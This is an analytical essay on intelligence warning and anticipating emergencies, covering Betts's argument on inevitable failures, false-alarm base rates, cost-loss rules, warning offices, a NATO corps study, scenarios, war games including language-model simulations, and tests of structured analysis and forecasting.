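Governments usually respond to a failure by reorganising. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argues that reorganisation can't prevent major failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people have conflicting views of it, and reforms decay. He also thinks that leaders' psychology causes more of the major failures than analysts' oversights do. Most proposed remedies create new problems.

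Assuming the worst can keep organisations from missing signs of an attack, but false alarms can make later warnings less credible. In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. No war came in May. According to Betts, who attributes this account to the scholar Michael Handel, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not win the argument in October, when he was right.

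An organisation can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues soon learn that he would do so whatever the evidence, and they discount what he says. A leader could instead have rival agencies argue in front of him. But when the data are poor and time is short, this strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones, and a non-expert has to choose between experts. Betts, who served briefly on the National Security Council staff, recalls that even in a junior post he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

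Merging offices might at least bring the evidence together. A US commission on weapons of mass destruction recommended more joint centres in 2005 for this reason. According to the CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts objects that the centres reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers to sharing, and become large bureaucracies themselves.

Two cases from the 1970s show why it is hard to write a good general rule for weighing raw reports against finished analysis. Before the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the October 1973 war, officials set aside raw warning signs because analysts had concluded in their finished reports that war was unlikely. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped before the Cyprus crisis but done harm before the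 October war.

Perhaps the best evidence for Betts's argument is in one of his footnotes. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed reforms such as a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a central evaluation unit and more independence for civilian intelligence. The United States already had a counterpart to every reform he lists, yet its agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

Betts's argument shows that such reforms aren't enough, but it doesn't show that they are useless. "Inevitable" means only that some failures will happen. An office that misses three emergencies in ten is much better than one that misses eight, and the argument doesn't establish which result a given reform would produce.

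### One alarm in fifty-seven

Betts also repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. The man reputedly said that worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, that he denied it each time, and that "I was only wrong twice." His record was excellent, but he was useless as a source of warning because he gave the same answer every year.

The arithmetic of rare events makes his attitude tempting. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet months. The emergency it looks for has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any month. Over 100,000 months of watching (100 countries for about 83 years), the results would on average be:

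| | Emergency | Quiet month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 5,085 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 1 in 57. Bayes' rule gives the same result by dividing the chance of a correct alarm by the chance of any alarm: (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.0177.

Catching more emergencies hardly increases the share of alarms that are right. Even if the system caught every emergency, only about 1 alarm in 51 would be right. Halving the false alarms helps considerably more, raising the share to 1 in 29. Adding a second system of the same quality would help most, provided its errors were independent of the first's. When both systems raised the alarm, they would be right about one time in four, though they would both raise it in only 81 per cent of emergencies. The gain would be much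 smaller if both systems used the same newspapers, because a false story would set off both.

An analyst who watches a single country with the original system gets an alarm about every 20 months, but a correct one only every 93 years on average. In a 30-year career, the analyst would see about 18 alarms, with a 72 per cent chance that all of them were false. Managers who learn from this experience to ignore the system still lose information, because an alarm raises the chance of an emergency from 0.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

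### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Meteorologists have a simple rule for acting on uncertain forecasts. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would avoid in an emergency, and *p* the probability of that emergency. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens, while skipping it loses *pL* on average. So the precaution is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

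Suppose the system raises an alarm about a country whose sudden collapse would cost a foreign government $500 million that good preparation could save. For $2 million, its embassy can update its lists of citizens, reserve aircraft and move some files. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of collapse is above 2/500, or 0.4 per cent, and the alarm indicates a probability of 1.8 per cent, so the embassy should act. Over 57 such alarms, it would spend $114 million and save $500 million once, but it would appear to have overreacted the other 56 times.

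A full evacuation costs $20 million, so it is justified only if the probability of an emergency is above 4 per cent, and the same alarm does not raise it that high. Evacuating at every alarm would cost $1.14 billion to save $500 million. But the embassy could take the cheap precautions and ask for an independent check. If the check also pointed to an emergency, the probability would rise to about 24 per cent, which would justify evacuating.

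The rule is only as reliable as the estimates of *C* and *L*. *L* is the loss that the precaution avoids, which may be a small part of the total damage. If updating lists and reserving aircraft saved only $100 million, the threshold would rise to 2 per cent and the embassy should not take the precaution. *C* has to include side effects as well. Elazar's alarm in May lost him the trust he needed in October, and an embassy that visibly packs its files may start the panic its staff fear.

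The person deciding may also stand to lose different things than the public does. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, points out that an official who acts on a false warning visibly loses political capital and reputation, while the blame for ignoring a true one is shared with predecessors, colleagues and the institution. Even a precaution that burdens the country little can therefore be a serious risk for the official. The officer proposes that senior leaders defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning that came to nothing. In the example above, they would have to do this 56 times out of 57, which would be hard for a minister to sustain.

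### Desks, priorities and agreed lines

Intelligence agencies commonly divide their analysts by country and topic. This builds knowledge, but an emergency that starts in the grain market and spreads through bank lending to street protests may not belong to any desk. Even an analyst who rejects Kerbel's rule of additivity may be allowed to write about only one part of the emergency.

Priority lists can make a gap in coverage permanent. A low-ranked country with few sources produces few alarming reports, so officials see no reason to move it up. To prevent this, managers would have to put some effort into quiet countries without evidence that it is needed, which is hard to defend at budget time.

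The habit of reporting only the most likely outcome also makes warnings less likely. In the example above, the most likely outcome every month is that there will be no emergency. Even in months with an alarm, the chance of no emergency is 98 per cent. An office that reports only the most likely outcome would never warn of this emergency, even if its probabilities were perfect. Proctor complains that analysts often cover the alternatives in a passing sentence that says they might be wrong but probably aren't. Giving the probability of an emergency would be more useful to the embassy, which could compare it with its thresholds.

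Once analysts have settled on a view, their agency tends to keep it as its "analytic line", which spares officials from hearing contradictory assessments from one day to the next. Proctor, drawing on Richards Heuer's work on the psychology of analysis, explains that such a line is hard to change because analysts need a mental picture of a problem to decide which information matters, and people form these pictures quickly but give them up slowly. The analyst who worked out the line is therefore badly placed to challenge it.

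Daily work leaves analysts little time for warning work. Officials keep asking about today's events, and in some offices an analyst's reviews and promotion depend partly on how much they publish. Proctor thinks individual analysts could learn to think in terms of warning, but doubts that ordinary analytic branches could do all the warning work under these incentives.

### Warning offices that come and go

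The United States has repeatedly tried the obvious remedy, a separate office whose staff only warn, and then closed it. In the 1950s an interagency Watch Committee and its National Indications Center looked for signs of a Soviet attack. The government replaced both with a smaller staff in 1975. Later that decade it created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose holder worked only on warning, and it abolished the post in 2011.

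Proctor cites a 2018 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that reformers had created, discarded and sometimes re-created warning roles over the years. Gentry and Gordon, historians of warning, regard the latest closure as a serious mistake. They say the agencies now rely on the idea that every analyst is a warning analyst, which could easily leave nobody doing the job.

Special warning offices have had successes. Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, wrote in a memo on 25 July 1990 that the chance of Iraqi military action against Kuwait was better than 60 per cent. Iraq invaded eight days later. But Arab leaders had been assuring Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and Allen did not persuade senior officials to change course.

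His case illustrates the weakness of the design. Warning specialists can think about unlikely events because they don't have to defend the agency's line, but for the same reason they are outsiders to the analysts who know the most about the country. Proctor expects dedicated teams to be better at considering possibilities, but he also expects disputes over who is responsible for what, and he doubts that the teams would get the access to leaders that they need.

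Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who wrote a book about ignored warnings, propose a small office inside the Executive Office of the President, with a deliberately vague mandate to look for emerging threats across all departments. This would solve the problem of access. Proctor thinks the office would probably face most of the other problems, and he is unsure who would track a threat once the office had found it. He doesn't count the emergencies caught and false alarms raised with and without a special office, so the case for one rests on argument and individual stories.

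### Inside a NATO corps

Researchers seldom get to watch an intelligence organisation at work. Spoor (2025) was able to do so for *Intelligence for a Complex Environment* because he is a Dutch army officer with a security clearance. He studied NATO's Multinational Corps Northeast, which is headquartered in Szczecin, Poland, and is responsible for the land defence of Poland and the Baltic states.

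Between May and October 2022, Spoor and two colleagues held 49 interviews with 56 people from nine units and commands, 42 of them intelligence staff. Security rules banned electronic devices, so they took notes by hand, and at least two researchers attended 40 of the interviews. Spoor grouped the answers first under the respondents' own terms and then under ideas from complexity science.

The corps had a formal list of intelligence requirements, which was supposed to guide everything else. One headquarters analyst called it "woefully outdated with a single focus on conventional forces". In practice, staff worked to a fixed weekly schedule of reports and briefings and dealt with whatever came up that day. Some staff said national sensitivities made the list difficult to change.

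In peacetime the corps had no authority to collect its own intelligence, so analysts relied on databases, personal contacts and public sources. This produced circular reporting, in which a claim from one source passes through several documents until it seems to come from several independent ones. A non-commissioned officer at one unit said he had no idea where 90 per cent of the information came from. Circular reporting makes agreement between reports unreliable as confirmation. In the false-alarm calculation, a second agreeing report can turn an alarm with a 1-in-57 chance of being real into one worth an evacuation, but only if it isn't a copy of the first.

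The staff also worked separately. Intelligence analysts covered Russian land forces, other branches covered economic and social matters, and a higher headquarters covered the Baltic Sea. They presented slides to one another at a weekly meeting, but participants rarely asked questions, and nobody combined the contributions into a single picture. Spoor found only one clear example of predictive analysis, a statistical study of patterns in the movements of Russia's Baltic Fleet. Analysts rarely received feedback, so they could hardly learn from their mistakes.

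In 2021 the Belarusian government brought in tens of thousands of migrants and directed them across the borders of Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. Those countries then moved some troops and resources from NATO duties to guard the frontier, which weakened the NATO corps without any fighting. Respondents who had watched only Russian military strength were more surprised than those who had looked more widely. Some of the evidence was years old, since Russia had reportedly steered refugees towards Finland and Norway in 2015.

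Exercises did not prepare the staff for this sort of surprise. The scripts gave them a lot of information about the enemy from the start, the exercises were too short for indirect effects to appear, and officers said that nobody in NATO ever failed one. But the corps also had some good practices. One officer began compiling public reports on the war in Ukraine without orders, and other units started asking for them. In Latvia, a small headquarters won praise for a meeting at which people discussed problems instead of presenting products.

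Spoor argues that the trouble goes deeper than poor management, and borrows a distinction from the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton. A puzzle has an answer that somebody could find, such as the number of North Korea's nuclear weapons. A mystery, such as whether North Korea will give them up, depends on future choices, but analysts know roughly which factors matter. In a "complexity", many actors respond to changing circumstances and analysts don't even know which factors to watch. Agencies are tempted to treat mysteries and complexities as puzzles too. Most of the corps staff believed they could establish cause and effect with enough sensors and reports.

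The interviews support the complaints about management better than they support this larger argument. Outdated requirements, missing sources and a lack of feedback would harm even an office that only counted tanks. Spoor studied a single corps in peacetime and did not measure whether it missed more emergencies than a differently organised corps would have. Many respondents said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had not surprised them, but they said so after it had happened, and hindsight may have influenced their answers. Their admission that they were surprised by how badly the Russian army fought is easier to believe.

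### Failing to see and failing to act

An organisation can also see an emergency coming and do nothing. In principle, a simple test distinguishes this from a failure to see the emergency: whether someone with the authority to act received a specific enough message in time. Betts considers the two inseparable in practice, because leaders and analysts influence each other throughout and leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

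The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved both. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The CIA knew by early 2000 that two al-Qaeda members, both future hijackers, might travel to the United States, but officials did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. That July an FBI agent in Phoenix had written a memo about extremists at flight schools, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had aroused suspicion. No one both knew all of this and was responsible for putting it together.

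The commission's report popularised the phrase "connecting the dots", which makes the job sound too easy. Spoor quotes Gary Klein and two other researchers on decision-making, who object that the phrase "misses the skill needed to identify what counts as a dot". The commission reported, for example, that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, and so had no list of indicators for such an attack. Such a list could have included flight training by suspected terrorists, and readers of the Phoenix memo would then have recognised its significance.

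The government also failed to act. Threat reporting was so heavy in the summer of 2001 that the director of the CIA later said the system was "blinking red", and on 6 August the President's daily brief carried an item about Osama bin Laden's determination to strike inside the United States. Most officials expected an attack overseas. The commission found that domestic agencies never mobilised because they had no direction or plan.

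The essay in The Cipher Brief treats that August brief as an example of what it calls the Warning Paradox, in which correct warnings fail to produce preventive action. Its main example is Ukraine in 2022. American intelligence predicted the invasion and its timing, and the government published much of what it knew, but most lethal aid and the heaviest sanctions came only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The author led a company's intelligence team at the time, and says the company moved people out of danger based on its own forecast. He blames the gap between warning and action partly on the lack of a named official responsible for turning warnings into decisions.

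Ukraine fits this pattern well, at least for Washington. The invasion surprised the German and French services, as Spoor notes, so in Berlin and Paris there was also a failure to see it coming. The August 2001 brief fits much less well. It mentioned signs of preparation for hijackings and surveillance of federal buildings in New York, but it gave no date and described no specific plot, and much of it was history. The author picks his cases from disasters that happened, so readers can't tell how often officials were right to wait. Under the cost-loss rule, an official who declines an expensive measure against a disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening has not failed, even if it happens.

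Experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 was an intelligence failure or a policy failure. The case for a policy failure starts with the long record of warnings. American intelligence agencies told Congress in January 2019 that the country remained vulnerable to the next pandemic, and public health experts had been saying so for years. The Cipher Brief essay counts the pandemic as a case in which leaders ignored correct warnings.

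Erik Dahl, who studies why warnings succeed, disagrees in *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023). He argues that such broad warnings seldom move anyone, and that leaders act when they receive specific warnings and are willing to listen. The general forecasts of a pandemic were right, but in his view neither the intelligence agencies nor the medical surveillance systems gave specific enough warning early enough. He does not excuse the leaders who were slow to respond once they knew more. Proctor adds that Dahl warns against setting the standard for a successful warning too low, and wants analysts to push harder when they think nobody is listening. Proctor leaves open how hard they can push before they are advocating a policy.

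Dahl seems right that a health minister could not have used a general forecast of a future pandemic to decide what to do in January 2020. But such a forecast could have justified buying masks in 2019, a cheap precaution against a loss of trillions of dollars. Taiwan's government also did not wait for a specific warning. On 31 December 2019, its health officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers, with little more to go on than reports of unexplained pneumonia in the city.

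## Scenarios, games and horizon scanning

Taiwan's health officials reacted quickly to the reports from Wuhan partly because they had been through the SARS epidemic of 2003. Few governments have such experience of the next emergency they face. Several methods are meant to make up for that lack of experience by getting people to think about futures they would otherwise ignore.

### Horizon scanning

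Horizon scanning is a search for weak signals across many subjects at once. The idea of a weak signal comes from business. In 1975 Igor Ansoff, a scholar of corporate strategy, published an article on how companies could prepare for surprises. The oil crisis of 1973 had caught large firms off guard even though forecasts of it were available, in some cases on the managers' own desks. Ansoff thought ordinary planning waits for solid information, which leaves little time to act. He proposed that a firm should match its response to what it knows. When managers have only a vague sense of threat, they watch more closely. Once they can say where the threat would come from, they can make the firm more flexible, for instance by finding another supplier. They commit large sums only when they know what form the threat will take.

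Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, looks for developments that could disrupt life in Canada. Its staff read widely, talk to experts and write a short description of each possible disruption. For a 2024 report they described 35, including a civil war in the United States, and asked more than 500 people inside and outside government how likely each was, how much damage it would do and how soon it might come. A world in which people cannot tell what is true ranked near the top.

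Such a list is hard to judge because, with 35 entries and loose dates, some will probably come true regardless of the office's skill. Counting the large disruptions it left out after ten years would be a fairer test than counting its hits. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* treats horizon scanning and foresight as separate methods, but its definition of foresight also starts with scanning for signals. In practice, the list is mostly used as material for scenarios.

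### Building scenarios

A scenario is a story about how the future could unfold, detailed enough to plan around. A common way to write a set of scenarios is to start from a decision, list the forces that could affect it, and pick two that are both important and uncertain. Suppose Canadian trade officials are deciding whether to invest in the crossing between Windsor and Detroit. They might choose American tariffs, which could be low or high, and American politics, which could be orderly or chaotic. Combining these gives four futures. The officials write a story for each one and ask how the investment would do in it. If it pays off only with low tariffs and orderly politics, they may prefer a smaller investment that they can expand later.

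The result depends heavily on who takes part. Dalhousie University's *How scenario planning could help Canadian policymakers deal with American political chaos* (2024) warns that inviting a representative from every part of an organisation can lead to turf wars and reinforce existing arrangements. The exercises also favour elite groups, such as experts and company executives. The method widens the range of futures only along the lines that its participants choose. A group of trade officials, for example, will probably choose tariffs as one of the two forces, and all four of their futures will then depend on tariffs.

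### War games and simulated societies

In a war game, players face surprises created by other people. The organisers write a starting situation, assign roles and set rules. Players make decisions, umpires decide the results, and players deal with the consequences in the next round. The organisers get a record of who did what and why. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, say that war games give an insight into wartime decisions that is otherwise available only in combat, although they are neither predictive nor complete replicas of reality. They also cite Thomas Schelling's remark that no one, however imaginative, can list the things that would not occur to them. In a war game, an opponent can do some of the things a player would not have thought of.

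A game follows only one path, and another team might have taken a different one. Computer simulation makes it easy to try thousands. In an agent-based simulation, the programmer writes rules for many artificial people or groups, lets them react to one another, and watches what the whole population does. Granovetter's crowd of 100 is a very small example. *Anticipatory Intelligence and Adaptive Influence* (Kerbel and Pike, 2020) proposes that intelligence services use such models as virtual laboratories, where officials could try out a policy before applying it to a real country.

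One example is Long House Valley in Arizona, whose inhabitants left around 1300. Modellers tried to reproduce its archaeological record from 800 to 1350 with simulated people who all had the population's average life span and birth rate. The model did not fit the record until they let individuals differ in how long they lived and when they had children. Differences between individuals also mattered in Granovetter's model of riots.

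But the modellers knew the record they were trying to reproduce and could adjust the model until it fitted. Analysts who simulate next year's protests can't do that. Kerbel and Pike accept that such tools help people understand a system but will not give them the right policy. I define the limit more narrowly. A simulation can show that a cascade is possible under stated rules, but somebody still has to find out whether real people follow those rules.

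### Games with language models

Good war games take a lot of time and expertise. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* mentions one game about advanced AI that took about a month of work to refine, and whose organisers had no experts to play the Chinese government. The essay describes a tool called grim, built for Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes. When a player types an action into a chat, one language model lists possible outcomes with a weight for each, the program draws one at random, and another model works it into the story. Players can also ask what their character would already know, or supply a fact for the game to treat as true.

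The developers hope to run 5 to 100 times as many serious games. They report that players who appeared as themselves often spent their first moves making sure their families were safe, so the developers now recommend storing food and agreeing on meeting points beforehand. In a game about an outbreak, one player tried to reach contacts at the World Health Organization.

They report no test of whether the outcomes are realistic, and more games will not provide one, because the variety in the results reflects the model's assumptions about the world. If the model gives a government's collapse a weight of 2 per cent when it should be 20, every game will repeat the mistake.

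Comparing models with people is a more direct test. In 2024 Max Lamparth of Stanford University and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and experts made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions, and some models were more violent than others. When the researchers had a model write out the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Making the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths also made little difference, which is a serious defect in a game meant to show how different people react.

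Those models were much weaker than the ones available now. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They bluffed and reasoned about what the opponent believed, and they never chose to give way, even under heavy pressure. Real leaders sometimes give way, as Khrushchev did over Cuba. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for studying strategy if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. His games show that the newer models are more skilled at strategy, but not how closely they resemble people, because he compared them with one another and not with human teams.

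### Premortems and alternative analysis

In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a group imagines that its plan or judgment has failed badly, and each member writes down how it happened. The group then looks for ways to prevent those failures. For example, analysts who expect a government to survive would imagine that it fell last night and that nobody warned the minister. Explaining a failure that everyone has agreed to assume is easier than telling a colleague that they are wrong. The exercise needs only the group and perhaps half an hour.

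Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 university students, who assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than a general critique or a list of pros and cons did. This reduction is probably useful because most people are overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the students could tell a bad plan from a good one.

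In the CIA, the premortem is one form of alternative analysis, a set of structured ways to challenge assumptions or consider other outcomes. Devil's advocacy and what-if exercises are older examples. Fishbein and Treverton (2004) say in *Rethinking “Alternative Analysis” to Address Transnational Threats*, a paper from the agency's Sherman Kent Center, that these techniques had not been particularly effective because analysts used them sporadically, and usually as an extra after the main work was finished.

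Fishbein and Treverton also think the usual form suits questions about states better than questions about terrorist cells and smuggling networks. An analyst can ask what would happen if a particular state acquired a nuclear weapon. Cells and networks are smaller, more numerous and less bound by precedent, so they raise too many such questions, and analysts have too little solid information to answer them. Fishbein and Treverton therefore want a continuous conversation in which analysts with different backgrounds compare hunches and look for what doesn't fit. It would include short premortems and blogs where analysts could post half-formed ideas for others to criticize.

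Their models are organisations that rarely have accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, whose staff treat every small failure as information about the whole system. They also describe a New England hospital where anaesthetists had repeatedly misdiagnosed breathing problems. Surgical teams there began going through the possible causes aloud before settling on one, and the error rate fell sharply.

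The hospital example is encouraging, but a surgical team learns within minutes whether it was right, while a warning analyst may wait ten years and has usually moved to another assignment by then. Fishbein and Treverton offered their proposals to invite debate and further research, and did not test them on intelligence work.

Wider thinking can also be lost in editing. In the National Academies' workshop record, *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018), Klein describes an American analyst who saw that the conditions dividing East and West Germany had changed and that the country could reunify, some years before it did. The analyst's superiors published the resulting paper with so many caveats that little of its argument remained. Klein concludes that agencies already have plenty of insights and should stop suppressing them. One anecdote can't show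 how many of the suppressed ideas were good.

### Turning a scenario into a watch list

A scenario helps with warning only if somebody can tell whether it is coming true. *Combating Surprise*, an article published by the CIA, proposes that analysts lay out a path of steps or conditions leading up to a future event. Each visible step can become an indicator.

In one scenario, wheat prices rise in a country with an American naval base, and the government can't afford to keep bread cheap. Protests begin in the capital and spread to towns with army garrisons. Depositors lose confidence in the banks, conscripts refuse to disperse a crowd, and the government falls within six months.

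For each indicator, the analyst should ask how likely it is if the government is going to fall, and also how likely it is if the government is going to survive. Dividing one answer by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the indicator is worth as evidence. The figures here are invented:

| Indicator | If the government will fall | If it will survive | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
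| Bread price rises by half in a month | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Protests in the capital | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Protests in five cities on one day | 60% | 6% | 10 |
| Banks limit withdrawals | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Soldiers refuse to disperse a crowd | 50% | 1% | 50 |

Protests in the capital are the sign most likely to appear if the government is about to fall, but they are nearly useless as a warning because the capital usually has protests anyway. An analyst who builds the list of signs from the scenario alone sees only the left-hand column of figures, which shows how likely each sign is if the government is about to fall, and may well put protests at the top.

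Suppose a government's chance of falling within six months starts at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. A jump in the bread price and protests in the capital together multiply them by 4.75, to 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. Protests in five cities have a ratio of 10, which would raise the chance to 71 per cent if they were independent of the earlier signs. They are not independent, because expensive bread causes protests everywhere, including in countries whose governments survive. If that cuts the ratio to 4, the chance is 50 per cent.

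The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the bread price stays flat, the odds fall to a seventh of what they were and the chance drops below 1 per cent. An indicator's absence can therefore be very reassuring, even if its appearance would be only weak evidence. But this depends on observers being able to see the sign. If they hear of only one mutiny in five, hearing of none lowers the odds by about a tenth, whereas it would halve them if they heard of every mutiny.

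American agencies have compiled indicator lists since about 1948, at first to detect Soviet preparations for war. They based the lists on the steps any army must take before it attacks, what they knew of Soviet doctrine, and how Soviet forces had behaved in earlier crises. Even a major mobilisation turned out to involve only a small share of the indicators on a long list, and collectors could expect to see only a fraction of those.

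The agencies also tried sorting indicators into early and late ones, but largely gave up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 had reached the border in early May and waited more than three months. Preparations for the 1956 intervention in Hungary took a few days. In the bread scenario, the soldiers' refusal is by far the strongest sign, but its timing could vary too. It might come months before the fall or on the same day.

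Checking off items on an indicator list has never produced a warning by itself, according to long experience in American warning work, and every crisis includes events that nobody had listed. Much of the benefit comes from making the list, because analysts who know an army's fuel depots have to work with analysts who know how wars start, and both learn what they would need to see.

### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

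The best-tested method in this family is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

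Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested this method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, had half a day's training and used the method, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 items of evidence such as his language. They knew how common each feature was in each tribe and how large the tribes were, so there was a correct answer, the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

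Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well.

The method did change how people worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well each item of evidence distinguished between the tribes, compared with 8 of the untrained analysts, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 1. But only 3 of the trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained. Heuer's table has no place for base rates such as these. The Conda made up 30 per cent of the population and the Acanda 5 per cent, so if the evidence had fitted both equally well, the man would have been six times as likely to be Conda, but the table would have scored the two tribes equally.

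Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the instruction to count just the inconsistent evidence. The result therefore applies to the method as analysts use it after a short course, which is what an agency would get by paying for that training.

Although real cases don't come with exact percentages as this experiment did, Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but the experiment named all four tribes in advance, so it could not test whether the table prompts analysts to add a possibility nobody had considered. A table that does this could be useful even if it is a poor way to weigh evidence.

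Martha Whitesmith tested the version that the British government teaches, using a case based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Her study was small and had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But a trial with 191 law students also found no benefit, and the method as a whole brought little or no improvement across six published experiments.

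A statistical remedy worked much better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) took the probabilities that the same 50 analysts had given for the tribes. They adjusted each analyst's figures to add up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61 per cent.

### When imagining a future makes it seem likely

Scenarios can make that adding-up problem worse. *Mind Wide Open* summarises an exercise run by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions. He had some of the experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average, although only one outcome could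 happen.

The cause seems to be that a detailed story is easier to believe than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Quebec secedes, a 30 per cent chance that the rest of Canada then fragments, and a 50 per cent chance that Alberta then turns to the United States. The whole story has a 3 per cent chance of coming true.

Forecasts by open-minded experts who specialised in the country worsened most. Tetlock calls open-minded experts foxes and those who interpret everything through one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes usually predict better, but here the hedgehogs made smaller errors because they dismissed the strange scenarios.

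The experts also raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. I give this less weight than the sum of 158 per cent, which is wrong whether or not Canada breaks up. Two countries are too few to show whether the higher probabilities were less accurate. If a break-up had a true chance of 5 per cent and an expert raised their estimate from 1 to 5 per cent, the new estimate would be right but would still score worse in the 19 cases out of 20 where Canada stayed together.

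Later evidence suggests that the damage is avoidable. In a large forecasting tournament, instructors taught some participants to write scenarios, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent and not to predict too much change. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that less than an hour of this training a year improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, roughly as much as training in probability did.

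Tetlock himself came to favour combining the two approaches. According to *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021), scenario planners hold that there are too many possible futures to call any of them more than plausible, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) presents the combination as a way to avoid being surprised by rare events while still deciding which ones to prepare for. For the bread scenario, an office could ask forecasters whether banks will limit withdrawals by 1 March. The scenario raises a question that nobody would otherwise have thought to ask, and the forecasters estimate the odds so that the office does not judge them by how vivid the scenario is.

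### Judging scenarios by preparation

Defenders of scenarios say accuracy is the wrong test. Klein told the National Academies workshop that anticipatory thinking differs from forecasting because it includes preparing for unlikely events with large effects, and that agencies should not judge analysts on accuracy alone. The four scenarios for the Windsor crossing can't all come true, and their writers never claimed they would. The scenarios succeeded if they helped officials cope better with whatever happened.

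This reply is fair, but it replaces one claim with another that also needs evidence. The most famous testimony comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He said officers had played the war with Japan so often at the Naval War College that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. But he said this after the war was won, and the fleet had been surprised at Pearl Harbor.

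Exercises recorded before an emergency provide better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government bodies and health services took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and identified social care as a weak spot. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government had not carried out many of the recommendations, and care homes were among the places hit hardest. In 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and stranded people who had no cars. Hurricane Katrina did both the following year, before officials had finished the plans based on the exercise.

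In both cases, the players found real weaknesses in time for someone to fix them, but finding them was not enough. Neither exercise had a comparison group to show how much worse the response might have been without the exercise. A government could get that comparison fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which regional offices rehearse an emergency, then giving all of them an unannounced drill on a different one and timing their decisions.

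## Probability forecasts by people and by AI systems

A reader can check probability forecasts against what happened, which isn't possible with scenarios. For example, an analyst might give a government a 20 per cent chance of falling by July. After a few hundred forecasts like this, a reader can compare them with the outcomes and tell how good the analyst is. Such records show real skill on ordinary political questions. Skill at forecasting sudden emergencies is harder to judge, mainly because there are so few of them to score.

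### From a question to a number

Vague forecasts are safe for the forecaster. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on context. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can still say that it nearly did or that it eventually will.

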